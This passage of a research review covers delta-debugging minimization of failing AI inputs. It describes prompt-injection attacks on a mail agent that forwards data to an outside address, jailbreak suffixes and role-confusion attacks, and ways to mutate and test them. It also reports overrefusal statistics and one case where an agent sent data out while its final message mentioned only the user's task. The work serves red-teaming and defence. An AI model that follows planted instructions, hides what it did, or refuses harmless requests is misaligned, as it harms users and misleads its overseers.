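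Their ablation, on π0.5 and one group of tasks, measured how much relying on recordings weakens the search. The search succeeded 54.8 percent of the time when it scored variants on a fixed set of images, compared with 95.1 percent for the full method and 11.7 percent for random edits. A slightly different first reach moves the gripper to a different position, so the next image is one the recordings don't contain. Recordings of a mail agent have the same gap whenever a planted sentence leads the agent to open a file it didn't open in the recorded run.

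The reported figure of 41.6 model queries per success for the full method is less convincing. That count should include every query used for scoring, and scoring even a few variants on the images from two runs would take more than 41.6.

### Minimizing a difference instead of an input

The robot study's minimizer undid edits instead of deleting words, so each step moved the attack closer to a normal command. The result shows which changes turn a correct run into a failing one. Deleting words would have shown how little text is enough to make the robot put the bowl on the plate. One or two words might be enough, but they would no longer form a command to use the stove, and they wouldn't explain why the robot misreads such a command.

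For the supplier email, the minimizer tried deleting only F1 to F8 and kept the supplier's own text, so it was already minimizing the difference from a clean email. Suppose F6 works only because one of the supplier's own sentences, O4, mentions an unpaid invoice. Minimizing the difference leaves F3 and F6, the text the attacker had to add. Minimizing the whole email leaves F3, F6 and O4, which also shows the existing sentence the attack depends on. A tester needs to minimize the whole email to learn which ordinary emails are exposed.

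An attack can also differ from the clean input by leaving text out. If the clean email ends with a warning that the agent normally heeds, an attacker may succeed partly by omitting it. A minimizer that only deletes text would not reveal this, but one that undoes edits would test the email with the warning restored. The robot minimizer restores deleted letters in the same way.

The answer depends on which benign input the tester starts from. An email from another supplier would differ in hundreds of irrelevant ways, and ddmin would need many runs to eliminate them. Each edit must also make sense on its own. If the tester records two swapped letters as two substitutions, undoing only one produces a spelling that appears in neither version.

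When a benign input closely matches the attack, the remaining difference can suggest a repair. In the robot study, the edits were small corruptions, and running a spelling corrector on each instruction reduced the attack success rate from 95.1 to 31.8 percent. Replacing each instruction with the closest command on a fixed list reduced the rate to 7.4 percent, while the robot kept 94.2 percent of its normal performance. An agent that reads arbitrary email has no such list, so it can't use this more effective repair.

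### Shortening skill descriptions

*SkillReducer*, which applies ddmin to the clauses of skill descriptions, provides a larger test on text that agents use, though without an attacker.

Testing each deletion in the real agent would be slow, so ddmin uses a simulation that takes about two seconds per call. The simulation gives a model the shortened description, four similar ones, and one written to be easily confused with it, and the model must choose the right skill for every test query. After ddmin finishes, a model shortens the wording of the remaining clauses. *SkillReducer* installs the description in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, only after this step, and checks that the agent still loads the skill.

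The simulation was too optimistic. Of 600 skills, 64 didn't load even with their original descriptions. Among the other 536, the shortened description worked immediately for 252, or 47 percent. *SkillReducer* had to restore up to three deleted clauses for 245 skills and went back to the original description for 39. Some of these failures may have come from the rewording, since the real agent was tested only on text that had been both cut and reworded.

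The approach still seems sensible for attacks, because the simulation made thousands of decisions with little compute and runs on the real agent exposed its mistakes. When a minimized injection fails in a fresh run, restoring clauses one by one is also a good alternative to starting over. The tester can put back whichever deleted fragment raises the failure rate most, although the result may no longer be 1-minimal.

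*SkillReducer* shortens a skill's main instructions by classifying paragraphs as rules, background, examples or templates, and keeping only the rules permanently in the context. It doesn't use ddmin on these instructions. Agents did at least as well with 86 percent of the shortened skills as with the originals, but this method doesn't show that each remaining rule is necessary.

### Removing steps from a coding agent's run

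A coding agent often tries several fixes before its tests pass, and edits from the abandoned attempts can remain in the final patch. *Reducing AI-Generated CodeSlop via Agent Trajectory Minimization* (Mathai, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Linux kernel repair in which only three of the 21 lines the agent changed were necessary. The paper's tool, TRIM, uses the record of the agent's run to find the unnecessary changes.

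TRIM first tries removing all the edits the agent made between two test runs, then all the remaining edits to one file, and finally single edits. At each level it works backward from the latest edits, reruns the tests after each removal, and repeats until it can remove nothing more. The result is 1-minimal in terms of the agent's edits, but TRIM keeps all of an edit that contains both useful and useless lines.

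Mathai and colleagues compared TRIM with delta debugging on kernel repairs by the CrashFixer agent. Delta debugging worked on blocks of the final patch, without access to the agent's run.

| | TRIM | Delta debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changed lines removed | 32.9% | 31.5% |
| Test runs in total | About 2,600 | About 5,200 |
| Most test runs for one bug | 16 | 43 |

Since one kernel test takes about 30 minutes, the worst case falls from 21.5 hours to 8. The difference in lines removed was not statistically significant. TRIM probably needs fewer tests because edits made between two test runs tend to belong to the same attempt, so a single test can be enough to rule out a whole failed attempt. But the two methods also delete different units, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from grouping.

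Skipping the repeated passes saved another 8 percent of the tests and gave the same patch in 96.4 percent of cases. Asking a model to shorten the patches was much less effective. It removed at most 13.4 percent of the changed lines on average, and 3.8 to 44.9 percent of the results were unusable, depending on the setup.

A shortened patch can pass the tests and still be wrong. On a separate benchmark of Python repositories, three of 330 shortened patches failed hidden tests that the originals had passed. A minimizer for attacks has a similar weakness if its oracle checks only part of what the agent did.

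TRIM applies the remaining edits and runs the tests without rerunning the agent. This shows whether those edits are enough for the repair, but not whether the agent would have found the repair without its failed attempts. A tester could apply the same method to an attack by deleting some of the recorded tool calls and executing the rest in a sandbox. In the supplier example, the recorded forwarding call already contains the outside address, so it still causes the leak after the tester deletes the lookup, even though the agent would never have made that call without the lookup.

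The grouping could also work for fresh runs. In a long conversation, a tester could remove whole turns first, then individual messages, then sentences, starting with the latest each time. Removing a late turn leaves everything before it unchanged, so the tester can replay more of the run than if they removed an early one.

### Little published work on injections

Published studies that minimize injections against tool-using agents are hard to find. *IterInject* (2026) comes close in how it searches for attacks. It keeps a scored bank of disguises for the planted text, tries them in order and refines each one based on the agent's response. The outline of its method has no step that removes text from a successful attack.

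Most work on minimizing prompts has other goals. The methods that *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* lists as related work choose worked examples or find effective combinations of tokens. *DDOR* deals with refusals of harmless requests. In both cases, the tests cover a model's answers to prompts, not a series of tool calls. The robot study tests every reduction on a complete run, but it starts from a one-line instruction.

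Nobody seems to have measured how much minimizing shortens an injection, how many agent runs it takes, or whether the short version works as often as the original. A tester could supply these figures by minimizing even a few dozen injections and recording each one's length and failure rate before and after, and the number of runs. Doing this once with replay and once with fresh runs would be worthwhile, because the evidence on how often the two disagree comes from robots and skill descriptions.

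## What a minimal failing prompt reveals, and when it misleads

When delta debugging shrinks a failing input for an ordinary program, the result often points to the fault. *SEDCoT* (Entin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to C programs that a language model translated from COBOL. If the shortest failing input is empty or a single character, the cause is typically that COBOL gives variables starting values automatically. A developer can confirm this by reading the code.

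A tester who has reduced the supplier email to F3 and F6 still has to work out why those two fragments make the agent forward a message, because a language model has no line of code that would explain it. Two studies from 2026 use minimized prompts to explain a model's behavior, although neither concerns attacks. One looks for the source of wrong answers, and the other measures how much of a working prompt a model needs.

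### One faulty rule in 502 paragraphs

Before testing anything, Zhu and colleagues narrow the input by having the model cite the parts it used. They wrap each sentence or paragraph in a unique marker and instruct the model to quote the marked segments its reasoning relies on. Each marker is a hash, a short code computed from the enclosed text, so a program can check whether the model quoted the segment exactly. The list of cited segments is called a trace.

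To test whether traces are reliable, they asked 11 models questions about an invented family. Answering meant combining several facts from the prompt, for example to identify someone's cousins. Given only the segments it had cited, each model answered every question correctly. Without those segments, ten models were right at most 5 percent of the time. Llama 4 Maverick was right 23.3 percent of the time, because it sometimes found a longer chain of relationships that led to the same answer.

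They then used the method on a system at Amazon that checks whether staff have entered contract terms correctly. During development, the system kept reporting that two account numbers differed when they were the same. The input had 502 marked paragraphs, of which the model cited 21. Delta debugging reduced these to three in 28 runs: a paragraph of the instructions, an account number in the contract and the matching entry in the data. The instructions required 12-digit account numbers to match strictly, so the system treated the same number with and without hyphens as a difference. After developers rewrote the rule and added examples of hyphenated numbers, the error disappeared.

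Most of that reduction, from 502 paragraphs to 21, came from the model's citations. If the model had not cited the faulty rule, delta debugging would never have tested it. This risk is greater with attacks. In Shaw's one successful attack on a frontier model, the agent sent the data out but mentioned only the user's task in its final message. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning can differ from what produced its answer. Citations are therefore a good way to decide which deletions to try first, but a fragment the model didn't cite may still have affected its behavior.

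Their tests also differ from ordinary minimization, which deletes segments from the input. They instead write the beginning of the model's response, including only some of the citations, and let the model finish it. This shows which citations lead to the wrong answer, but uncited text in the context may still influence it.

Of the three remaining segments, only the rule was wrong, but the failure depended equally on the two correct account numbers. Zhu and colleagues' benchmark has the same feature. They planted false facts in a 42-segment description of a family and asked questions that depended on them indirectly. The model cited 13 segments, and delta debugging reduced these to seven, including the planted errors. The seven were 1-minimal, so any true statements among them were as necessary for the wrong answer as the false ones. Minimization finds what a failure depends on, but someone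 still has to judge which part is at fault.

### Comparing citations across runs

When the same input sometimes gives the right answer and sometimes the wrong one, Zhu and colleagues use a suspiciousness score instead of deletions. For a segment *s*,

score(*s*) = (failing runs that cite *s* / all failing runs) − (passing runs that cite *s* / all passing runs)

The score runs from −1 to 1. A high score suggests that the segment misleads the model, while a very low score suggests that the model makes errors when it overlooks the segment.

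Suppose the agent reads the supplier email ten times and wrongly forwards a message in six of the runs. With invented citation counts, the scores might be:

| Segment | Cited in failing runs | Cited in passing runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0.83 |
| F3 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0.75 |
| F5 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 0.00 |
| The user's request for a summary | 1 of 6 | 4 of 4 | −0.83 |

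Ten runs are enough to rank every segment, including the user's request, which ddmin never tries to delete. But the score measures only correlation. If the agent usually quotes F5 whenever it quotes F6, the two will score about the same even if F5 has no effect. The tester has to delete F5 to find out whether it has one.

The score helped with a second fault in Amazon's system, which sometimes gave the wrong figures for a customer's spending commitments. Ten runs on one input produced three different answers. A passage in the main contract scored high, as did an instruction to look for commitments "in the main contract or in the contract amendments". Both documents contained figures, and the instruction didn't specify which took precedence. After a coding assistant added a sentence giving precedence to the amendments, all ten runs gave the correct answer.

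In that case, Zhu and colleagues had no reference answer, so they counted the most common answer as correct. In the example they use to illustrate the score, ten runs on a question about cloud software give seven "yes" answers and three "no" answers, so the calculation treats "no" as the failure. But earlier in the paper, "yes" is the wrong answer to the same question. If it is wrong here too, every score has the wrong sign. Majority vote would lead to the same mistake with an agent that forwards the email in 70 percent of runs, so a tester should label the runs with the oracle instead.

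### What a working prompt can lose

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* minimizes a prompt that produces the right output, instead of the usual failing prompt. Its method, DD-FSM, applies ddmin to a 1,749-character worked example that shows a model how to break a request for a Python function into numbered requirements and combine them in a logical formula. ddmin keeps a deletion only if the model still produces the expected formulas for two test cases, both on the first run and on a repeat.

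The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each at two temperatures. On average, ddmin removed 65.3 percent of the characters, ranging from 38.4 percent for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3 percent for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Part of the worked example | Characters removed, on average |
|---|---|
| Notes on how one request relates to the previous one | 72.6% |
| Labels of the requirements | 53.6% |
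| Logical formulas | 50.6% |
| Requirements, including their text | 45.5% |
| Labels of the requests | 42.6% |

The paper concludes that models need the identifiers and logical structure of an example but not its prose. This is true only in relative terms, because the reductions also removed about half the characters in the labels and formulas. They kept a slightly larger share of the requirements, which are mostly ordinary English, than of the requirements' labels. The rates also varied widely between reductions, with standard deviations of 17 to 26 percentage points, so the order of the last four rows is uncertain.

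Larger models generally needed less of the example, but ddmin removed an average of 68.2 percent of it for Gemma-2-9b and only 51.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, which is almost the same size. The researchers found that a model's family predicts the reduction better than its size does. However, each of the six families in that analysis contains just one model, so the result mostly means that a model's two reductions were similar.

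The researchers then gave each minimized prompt to the other five models:

| Temperature | Combinations with usable output | Average accuracy when usable | Average if unusable output counts as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 of 30 | 78.1% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 28 of 30 | 75.1% | 70% |

ddmin reduced the same text for Qwen-2.5-32b at two temperatures. At temperature 0, the minimized example was about 63 tokens long and worked on none of the other models. At temperature 0.5, it was about 97 tokens long and worked on all five, with an average accuracy of 93.4 percent. The researchers suggest that heavy reduction leaves a prompt that relies on one model's peculiarities. The shortest example, Llama-3.3-70B's at about 29 tokens, supports this, since its average accuracy on other models at temperature 0 was below 50 percent.

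One worked example and two test cases are a narrow basis for conclusions about attacks. Still, if a tester minimizes an injection on one model and then switches to another, the short version may stop working while the original still succeeds, so it makes sense to keep both.

### What "minimal" establishes

Let *S* be the set of fragments that remain and *p*(*S*) the agent's failure rate when the clean email contains only those fragments. If the tester wants to preserve a failure rate of at least *t*, then *S* is 1-minimal when

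*p*(*S*) ≥ *t*, and *p*(*S* without *f*) < *t* for every fragment *f* in *S*.

The first condition means that the fragments are sufficient for the failure, and the second means that each is necessary. Both hold only for the tested model, task, tools and surrounding email.

The second condition also applies only within *S*. If the original email contains a second, independent attack, deleting F3 stops the failure in the minimized email but not in the original.

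A 1-minimal result doesn't show how its fragments combine, either. All three patterns below lead to {F3, F6} if the tester preserves failure rates of at least 50 percent:

| Pattern (invented failure rates) | Neither | F3 only | F6 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fragments work only together | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Each adds to the risk | 5% | 45% | 45% | 85% |
| F6 does most of the work | 5% | 10% | 45% | 90% |

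A filter that blocks either fragment solves the problem in the first pattern, but in the second the agent still fails almost half the time. The reduction has too few runs to distinguish the two patterns, because a four-of-five rule with early stopping rejects the prompt with only F3 after two correct runs. Running each of the four combinations 20 times, for 80 runs in total, is usually enough. In 20 runs, F3 alone should produce about nine failures if its failure rate is 45 percent, and about one if the rate is 5 percent.

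### More than one minimal input

Suppose now that F2 and F3 are interchangeable, so the agent fails whenever F6 appears with either of them. A tester who deletes fragments one at a time from the start of the email removes F2, because the agent still fails with F3 and F6, and ends with {F3, F6}. A tester who starts from the end removes F3 first and ends with {F2, F6}. Both results are 1-minimal. A tester who has only the first result might block text like F3 and leave the agent open to an email containing F2 and F6.

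Repeating the reduction with the deletions in a different order can reveal other minimal sets. The sentences themselves should stay in their original order, because rearranging them could change their meaning. If two minimal sets are equally likely to turn up, five reductions find both 94 percent of the time. If a set turns up in only one reduction in ten, five reductions will miss it 59 percent of the time. At about 41 runs per reduction, five reductions of the supplier email take roughly 200 runs, or fewer if the tester reuses earlier results.

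Fragments that appear in every result, here F6, deserve the most attention. F2 and F3 can substitute for each other, so the tester can look for something they have in common, such as both leading the agent to look up an outside contact.

### Slippage

The agent may also fail on the shortened email for a different reason than it did on the original, which is called slippage. Agents are especially prone to slippage because many different errors can have the same outcome. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026) classified 961 failures of agents on ordinary tasks. Under a scheme with eight broad categories, 264 of them counted as incomplete work, but when the failures were grouped by cause, those 264 were spread over 163 groups. For example, some agents had planned a step without carrying it out, and others had stopped before saving a file. The exact number of groups means little, because a language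 model judged many of the borderline pairs and most groups contain a single failure. Still, an oracle that recorded only "incomplete" would have treated all 264 as the same failure.

In the supplier example, the original attack makes the agent look up an outside contact and forward a message to it. If the tester is minimizing the whole email and deletes a sentence saying that the accounts department already has the invoice, the agent may forward the invoice to that department. An oracle that counts any forwarded message as a success accepts the deletion, and the reduction can go on to discard F3 and F6, leaving a short email that contains no attack.

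Comparing recipients catches this case. The tester should also check that the address came from the same kind of lookup as in the original attack. Requiring an identical sequence of calls would be too strict, because the agent may read its messages in a different order without affecting the attack. The tester only needs to compare the harmful call and the earlier calls that supplied its arguments.

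Even when the shortened email triggers the same calls as the original, the cause may be different, especially if little of the email is left. In an extreme case, described in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed words from a text for as long as a neural model kept its prediction. The remaining words often made no sense to people, yet the model stayed highly confident. An agent could likewise forward a message after reading a few disconnected phrases that neither an attacker nor a supplier would write. Its behavior on such an email may have little to do with its behavior on the original.

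Keeping the supplier's own text in place, as in the running example, avoids most of this problem. A tester who has minimized the whole email can put the remaining fragments back into an ordinary email and see whether the agent still fails.

### Replacing a fragment instead of deleting it

Deleting F6 removes its meaning, its wording and its length all at once. If the agent then behaves correctly, any of these could be the reason. Replacing F6 while leaving everything else alone helps to separate them:

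| Replacement for F6 | If the agent still fails | If the agent behaves correctly |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated sentence of the same length | F6 mattered mainly as filler | Something in F6's content or wording matters |
| The same meaning in different words | The meaning is probably what matters | The original wording matters |
| A different meaning in a similar style | The style is probably what matters | The meaning matters |

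Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, used replacements of this kind to explain an attack that adds text imitating the model's private reasoning, including a justification for complying with a harmful request. The attack succeeded about 60 percent of the time on six models that otherwise complied at most 4 percent of the time. Deleting the added text would therefore stop most of these failures, and a tester might conclude that the justification had persuaded the model.

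The replacements contradict that explanation. When Ye and colleagues replaced plausible justifications with absurd ones, the success rate fell only from 63 to 60 percent. When they had a second model reword the added text to keep its argument but remove the features typical of the target model's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. The text's style mattered far more than its argument, which deletion alone could not have shown.

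A rewording can change more than the tester intends. The model that rewords F6 might weaken its meaning, drop a detail such as a name, or refuse to write the new version. Testers can make it less likely that one bad rewording decides the result by using several and checking each against the original.

### Testing the explanation on new tasks

An explanation that fits one email may not fit another. ProbeAgent tests explanations by building new tasks. For each failure, a language model records what the agent did wrong, at what stage, under what condition (the trigger), and what it should have done. ProbeAgent then tries to build three "sibling" tasks that keep the trigger but change other details, such as the subject, data or output format. For example, if an agent analyzed a spreadsheet but stopped without saving its report, a sibling task might ask it to query a database and save the answer.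 The same agent attempts each sibling up to three times, and a judge model decides whether the same error occurred.

Huang and colleagues count an explanation as describing the agent's general behavior if the error recurs in at least two thirds of the siblings. They tested 119 explanations:

| Outcome | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The error recurred in at least two thirds of the siblings | 20 |
| It recurred in fewer | 26 |
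| It recurred in none | 48 |
| Fewer than three siblings were tested | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, only 21 percent met the standard, and 51 percent had no support. The failures being explained came from ordinary tasks, and a model wrote the explanations, so a tester's reading of a minimal injection might be more reliable. Even so, these results are a reason not to trust a plausible account of a single run.

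Whether an error shows up again also depends on how often it occurs. If it occurs in 10 percent of runs, an agent that attempts three siblings three times each has a 39 percent chance of never showing it, even if the explanation is right. But one failure in three attempts is enough for a sibling to count, so an error that occurs in 30 percent of runs would reach the two-thirds standard 73 percent of the time. Reporting each sibling's failure rate would be more informative than a yes or no.

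The sibling tasks all contain the trigger, so this test can't show that the error disappears without it. If an agent often forgets to save files whatever the task, almost any trigger would seem to cause that error. To check for this, a tester can add a matched version of each sibling task with the trigger removed.

For the supplier email, this means choosing ten ordinary emails from other suppliers and running the agent on each with and without F3 and F6. Testing each version five times takes 100 runs in total. If the agent fails on nine of the ten emails with the fragments and on none without them, the explanation probably holds for supplier emails in general. If it fails on only three with the fragments, the tester should look for something those three have in common, such as a mention of an unpaid invoice.

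The new tasks need checking too. Before using a generated task, ProbeAgent confirms that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails, then has a second model review the instructions and scoring. Over 1,451 rounds of construction, the first check rejected 349 candidates and the review rejected another 638. The most common fault was a shortcut that earned credit without the intended work. Placing two fragments in real emails is much simpler than building a whole task, but a fragment can still end up where the agent never reads it. The log should include a record of the agent opening the email and receiving the planted text.

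### Evidence from inside the model

All of these checks treat the model as a black box. A tester with access to its weights can also look for the process that connects the fragments to the failure.

Ye and colleagues argue that their reasoning-style attack is an example of what they call role confusion. Chat models receive text with tags that mark its source, such as the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning. In their account, the model identifies the source mainly from how the text sounds, so it gives planted text that resembles a user's request the same authority as a real one.

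To measure this, they trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, using identical passages of web text under each tag so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then tagged an entire short conversation as user text. For the passages written in the style of model reasoning, the classifiers still put the probability that the text was the model's own reasoning at 85 percent on average.

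The agent experiment is closer to the supplier email. Ye and colleagues kept one harmful command fixed and planted it in web pages with 212 different surrounding texts. They measured how strongly the model's activations marked the command as coming from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group that scored lowest on this measure and 70 percent in the group that scored highest.

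This suggests that in {F3, F6}, one fragment may contain the command while the other only makes the command look like the user's. A tester who reads the second fragment for its topic would miss this and might build a filter for the wrong words. Planting fabricated reasoning was the most successful strategy in the public competition, which also fits this reading, but only loosely.

Ye and colleagues present strong evidence that role confusion predicts an attack's outcome, but weaker evidence that it causes that outcome. They changed the text and observed both the activations and the outcome, so the wording could have affected the two separately. A firmer test would change the activations while leaving the text alone. Ye and colleagues also ran the classifiers on only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

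In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) intervened inside the model to study jailbreaks made with GCG, which adds a string of meaningless tokens after a harmful request. Minimizing such a string would give a shorter meaningless string, so reading the result would not explain why the jailbreak works.

In a language model, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. Blocking the path to the formatting tokens just before the model's answer made the attacks fail almost every time, while blocking other paths only occasionally did. They then took 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same request and copied the attention output at those formatting tokens from the successful attack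 into the failed one, which made most of the failed attacks work. This path is therefore necessary for the attack and largely sufficient, much like a 1-minimal set of fragments, but the evidence concerns a process inside the model.

These experiments also showed that a GCG suffix does more than make the model begin its answer by agreeing, which is the effect GCG selects for. When Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied that opening themselves and blocked the path again, more than 60 percent of the attacks still failed for most suffixes. The suffix's other effect may be on the information reaching the last formatting token. In the upper layers of the model, successful suffixes dominated that information, and the harmful request contributed very little.

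The main analysis used Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, answering single requests without tools. An agent that reads a planted email midway through a long run may fail differently, particularly since most injections are readable text. A tester could still apply the method by blocking attention from F3 to the point where the model writes its forwarding call, and comparing the effect with blocking F6.

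A tester whose agent runs on a closed model can't do any of this directly. They can study the fragments in an open model only if the fragments make that model fail too, and the transfer results from DD-FSM show that a heavily minimized prompt may not. Even if both models fail, the reasons may differ, so the tester has to check any explanation from the open model on the closed one, using replacements and new emails.

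## Using minimal prompts to generate tests and repairs

A minimal failing input can also start a new search. *DDOR* uses minimized prompts this way to study overrefusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Overrefusal is the opposite of the supplier-email failure, where the agent does something it should have refused.

### From refused prompts to new tests

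DDOR creates new tests in four steps:

1. ddmin reduces each refused prompt, first by sentences and then by words. This leaves a minimal refusal-triggering fragment, which the model refuses on its own but stops refusing if any word is missing.
2. One language model sorts the fragments into ten sensitive topics. Another writes a new prompt that contains two fragments from the same topic but has a harmless purpose.
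3. Two judge models score the new prompt's harmfulness from 1 to 5. DDOR keeps it if neither judge gives a 5 and the average is between 1.5 and 3.5.
4. The model under test answers the remaining prompts, and a small classifier counts the refusals.

In the paper's example, one refused prompt is about a misleading email for a security exercise, and another is about harmless pranks. Minimization reduces them to "create misleading" and "convincing hoaxes". A new prompt uses both phrases in a question about a magic show. The judges give it an average score of 2.5, so DDOR keeps it, and the model refuses it.

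Both automatic checks did well when compared with human labels. The refusal classifier matched the human label on 394 of 400 responses. The judges missed only one of 198 harmful prompts, while the filter behind OR-Bench, an existing overrefusal benchmark, missed 56.

The researchers used OR-Bench's refused prompts as seeds for tests of six models. They compared the results with those from the original benchmark and from prompts that a model had rewritten in full. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused.

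| Model | OR-Bench | Whole-prompt rewriting | DDOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 70.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 | 66.2% | 61.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.4% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 44.1% | 48.2% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 17.3% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.4% | 12.1% | 38.4% |

The paper reports an average relative increase of 19.30 percent over OR-Bench, which is about eight percentage points. The true gain may be larger, because some of OR-Bench's prompts are harmful and the models were right to refuse them. In the sample that people labelled, at least 48 of the 150 supposedly harmless OR-Bench prompts were harmful.

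DDOR also produced more tests, between 962 and 1,225 per model, compared with 141 to 358 for whole-prompt rewriting. Much of this difference probably comes from combining fragments, since a few hundred fragments can form thousands of pairs. The researchers varied the number of fragments per prompt on Qwen3-30B:

| Fragments per prompt | Prompts written | Prompts kept | Share of kept prompts refused |
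|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,170 | 352 | 29.6% |
| 2 | 3,660 | 984 | 37.9% |
| 3 | 5,960 | 694 | 31.1% |

With three fragments, many prompts became harmful or nearly so, and the judges rejected 88 percent of them.

The one-fragment result matters most for attacks. The model had refused each of these fragments on its own, but it refused fewer than a third of the new prompts that contained one, because the surrounding text often cancelled the fragment's effect. This is another reason to test a minimal injection in several suppliers' emails.

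### Replacing the word that triggers a refusal

DDOR can also repair a refused prompt. In its example, a user asks how to kill a Python process running in the background, and the model refuses. If the model refuses any version that contains "kill", ddmin reduces the 11-word question to that word in six queries. A second model then replaces "kill" with "terminate" and keeps the other ten words, and the model under test answers the new question.

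The replacement also checks the reduction. A model might refuse the bare word "kill" for reasons unrelated to Python, which would be slippage. Changing only that word in the full question shows that it matters there too.

The headline figure of 69.19 percent for repairs is the average over OR-Bench and XSTest, a smaller set of handwritten prompts. The two results were quite different:

| | DDOR | Whole-prompt rewriting |
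|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench refusals repaired | 52.0% | 63.9% |
| Similarity to the original OR-Bench prompt | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| XSTest refusals repaired | 86.4% | 82.8% |
| Similarity to the original XSTest prompt | 0.80 | 0.79 |

OR-Bench prompts average 18 words, and XSTest prompts average eight. A longer prompt is more likely to contain a second trigger, which DDOR leaves in place because it looks for only one. The XSTest comparison seems to involve few prompts; DeepSeek's repair rate of 92.31 percent, for example, would fit 12 out of 13 prompts.

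Some OR-Bench prompts are harmful, and repairing one of these by rewording it until the model answers amounts to a jailbreak. TriageFuzz attacks models in much the same way, by concentrating its edits on the words that lead to refusal. The repair paper argues that harmful requests remain harmful after rewording and that models will still refuse them, but its repair experiments measure only the repair rate and the similarity.

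Finding a fragment took about 14 queries per prompt on average (roughly 11 on XSTest and 18 on OR-Bench). These reductions take little compute because the prompts are short and each test needs only one reply. Minimizing the supplier email took about 41 complete agent runs, each with many model calls.

The researchers also tried DDOR on Aider, a coding assistant, running on GPT-5-mini. Aider refused 191 of 482 harmless software requests, and rewording repaired 121 of the 191. The repair changes only the prompt, so the next developer who types "kill" will get the same refusal unless the rewording runs on every request.

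### Turning a minimal attack into a regression test

A regression test checks that an old failure hasn't come back. For the supplier email, the test is an ordinary email containing F3 and F6, along with the user's request, the tools, the oracle and the failure rate before the repair. The tester reruns it whenever the model, the system prompt or a tool changes.

If the repaired agent never fails in 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5 percent takes about 60 runs without a failure. When the model changes, the tester should also run the original email, since the minimized one may not work on the new model.

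The minimal attack is also a good seed for mutation. The original email has eight planted fragments, so an operator that rewrites one at random changes F3 or F6 only a quarter of the time. In the minimized email, which keeps only those two, every rewrite changes one of them, so the tester can learn which rewordings still work without using runs on filler.

A bad repair can pass a regression test. Suppose a developer adds a filter that blocks the exact wording of F6. The agent passes the test every time, but an attacker only has to change one word to get past the filter. The tester needs variants of the attack to find out whether the repair fixed the weakness or only blocked one string.

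### Holding out variants

Testing a repair on the variants the developer used to build it has the same problem on a larger scale. The tester should therefore keep some variants from the developer until the repair is finished.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) used this design to compare five defenses against jailbreaks. For each of six jailbreak strategies, a language model wrote 1,000 variants based on a few successful examples, and the researchers used these variants to adapt the defenses. They then tested each defense on new attacks of the same kind and on a version of the strategy left out of the examples. For a strategy that encodes requests, for example, the examples used a Caesar cipher and ASCII codes, and the held-out attacks used Morse code.

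Given one example per strategy, a fine-tuned classifier reduced the attack success rate by 99.6 percent on familiar attacks and 93.6 percent on unseen ones. Filters that matched text patterns cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but lost much more of their effect on unseen ones. Testing only on familiar attacks would have made the filters look nearly as good as the classifier.

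Peng and colleagues also measured how often each defense refused ordinary requests. The classifier refused only slightly more of them than before, but its training included requests from the same collection, which probably helped.

A tester could do the same for the supplier email in four steps:

1. Before the repair, generate variants of the minimal attack and keep those that reliably make the agent fail.
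2. Group the variants by origin, so that all descendants of one variant stay together. A random split would put near-copies on both sides.
3. Give some groups to the developer and hold out the rest. The held-out groups should include some from a different mutation operator or mutator model.
4. After the repair, run the minimal attack, both sets of variants and a set of ordinary emails.

The pattern of results shows what kind of repair it was. These figures are invented:

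| Repair | Failures on the minimal attack | Failures on variants the developer saw | Failures on held-out variants | Ordinary emails handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks one string | 0% | 85% | 85% | 98% |
| Blocks the known variants | 0% | 5% | 60% | 98% |
| Blocks nearly everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Fixes most of the weakness | 0% | 2% | 4% | 98% |

The ordinary emails should include some that resemble the attack, such as one in which a supplier legitimately asks the user to forward an invoice. Otherwise, a repair that blocks every email about forwarding could look perfect.

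If the developer uses the results from a held-out set to improve the repair, the next test needs new variants. The tester should also run a new search against the repaired agent, because a real attacker would adapt to the repair.

### Fine-tuning on a fuzzer's attacks

A developer can train the model on the attacks that a search has found instead of adding a filter. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 7B on 1,171 of TurboFuzzLLM's successful prompts, which cut the fuzzer's success rate in a new search to 26 percent.

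Goel and colleagues also replayed the old templates on 100 questions, and the share of questions on which at least one template worked fell from 100 to 35 percent. The training data included 971 prompts from the same combinations of templates and questions, so the replay did not test unseen attacks, and 35 percent is surprisingly high. The new search is the better test because it could create new templates, although it used the same 200 questions. They don't report how the model performed on ordinary tasks, so it may have become safer partly by refusing more.

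### Training the attacker and the agent together

A fixed set of attacks stops being challenging once the agent has learned to resist them. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by training an attacker alongside the agent, so that each had to respond to the other's improvements. Both started from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

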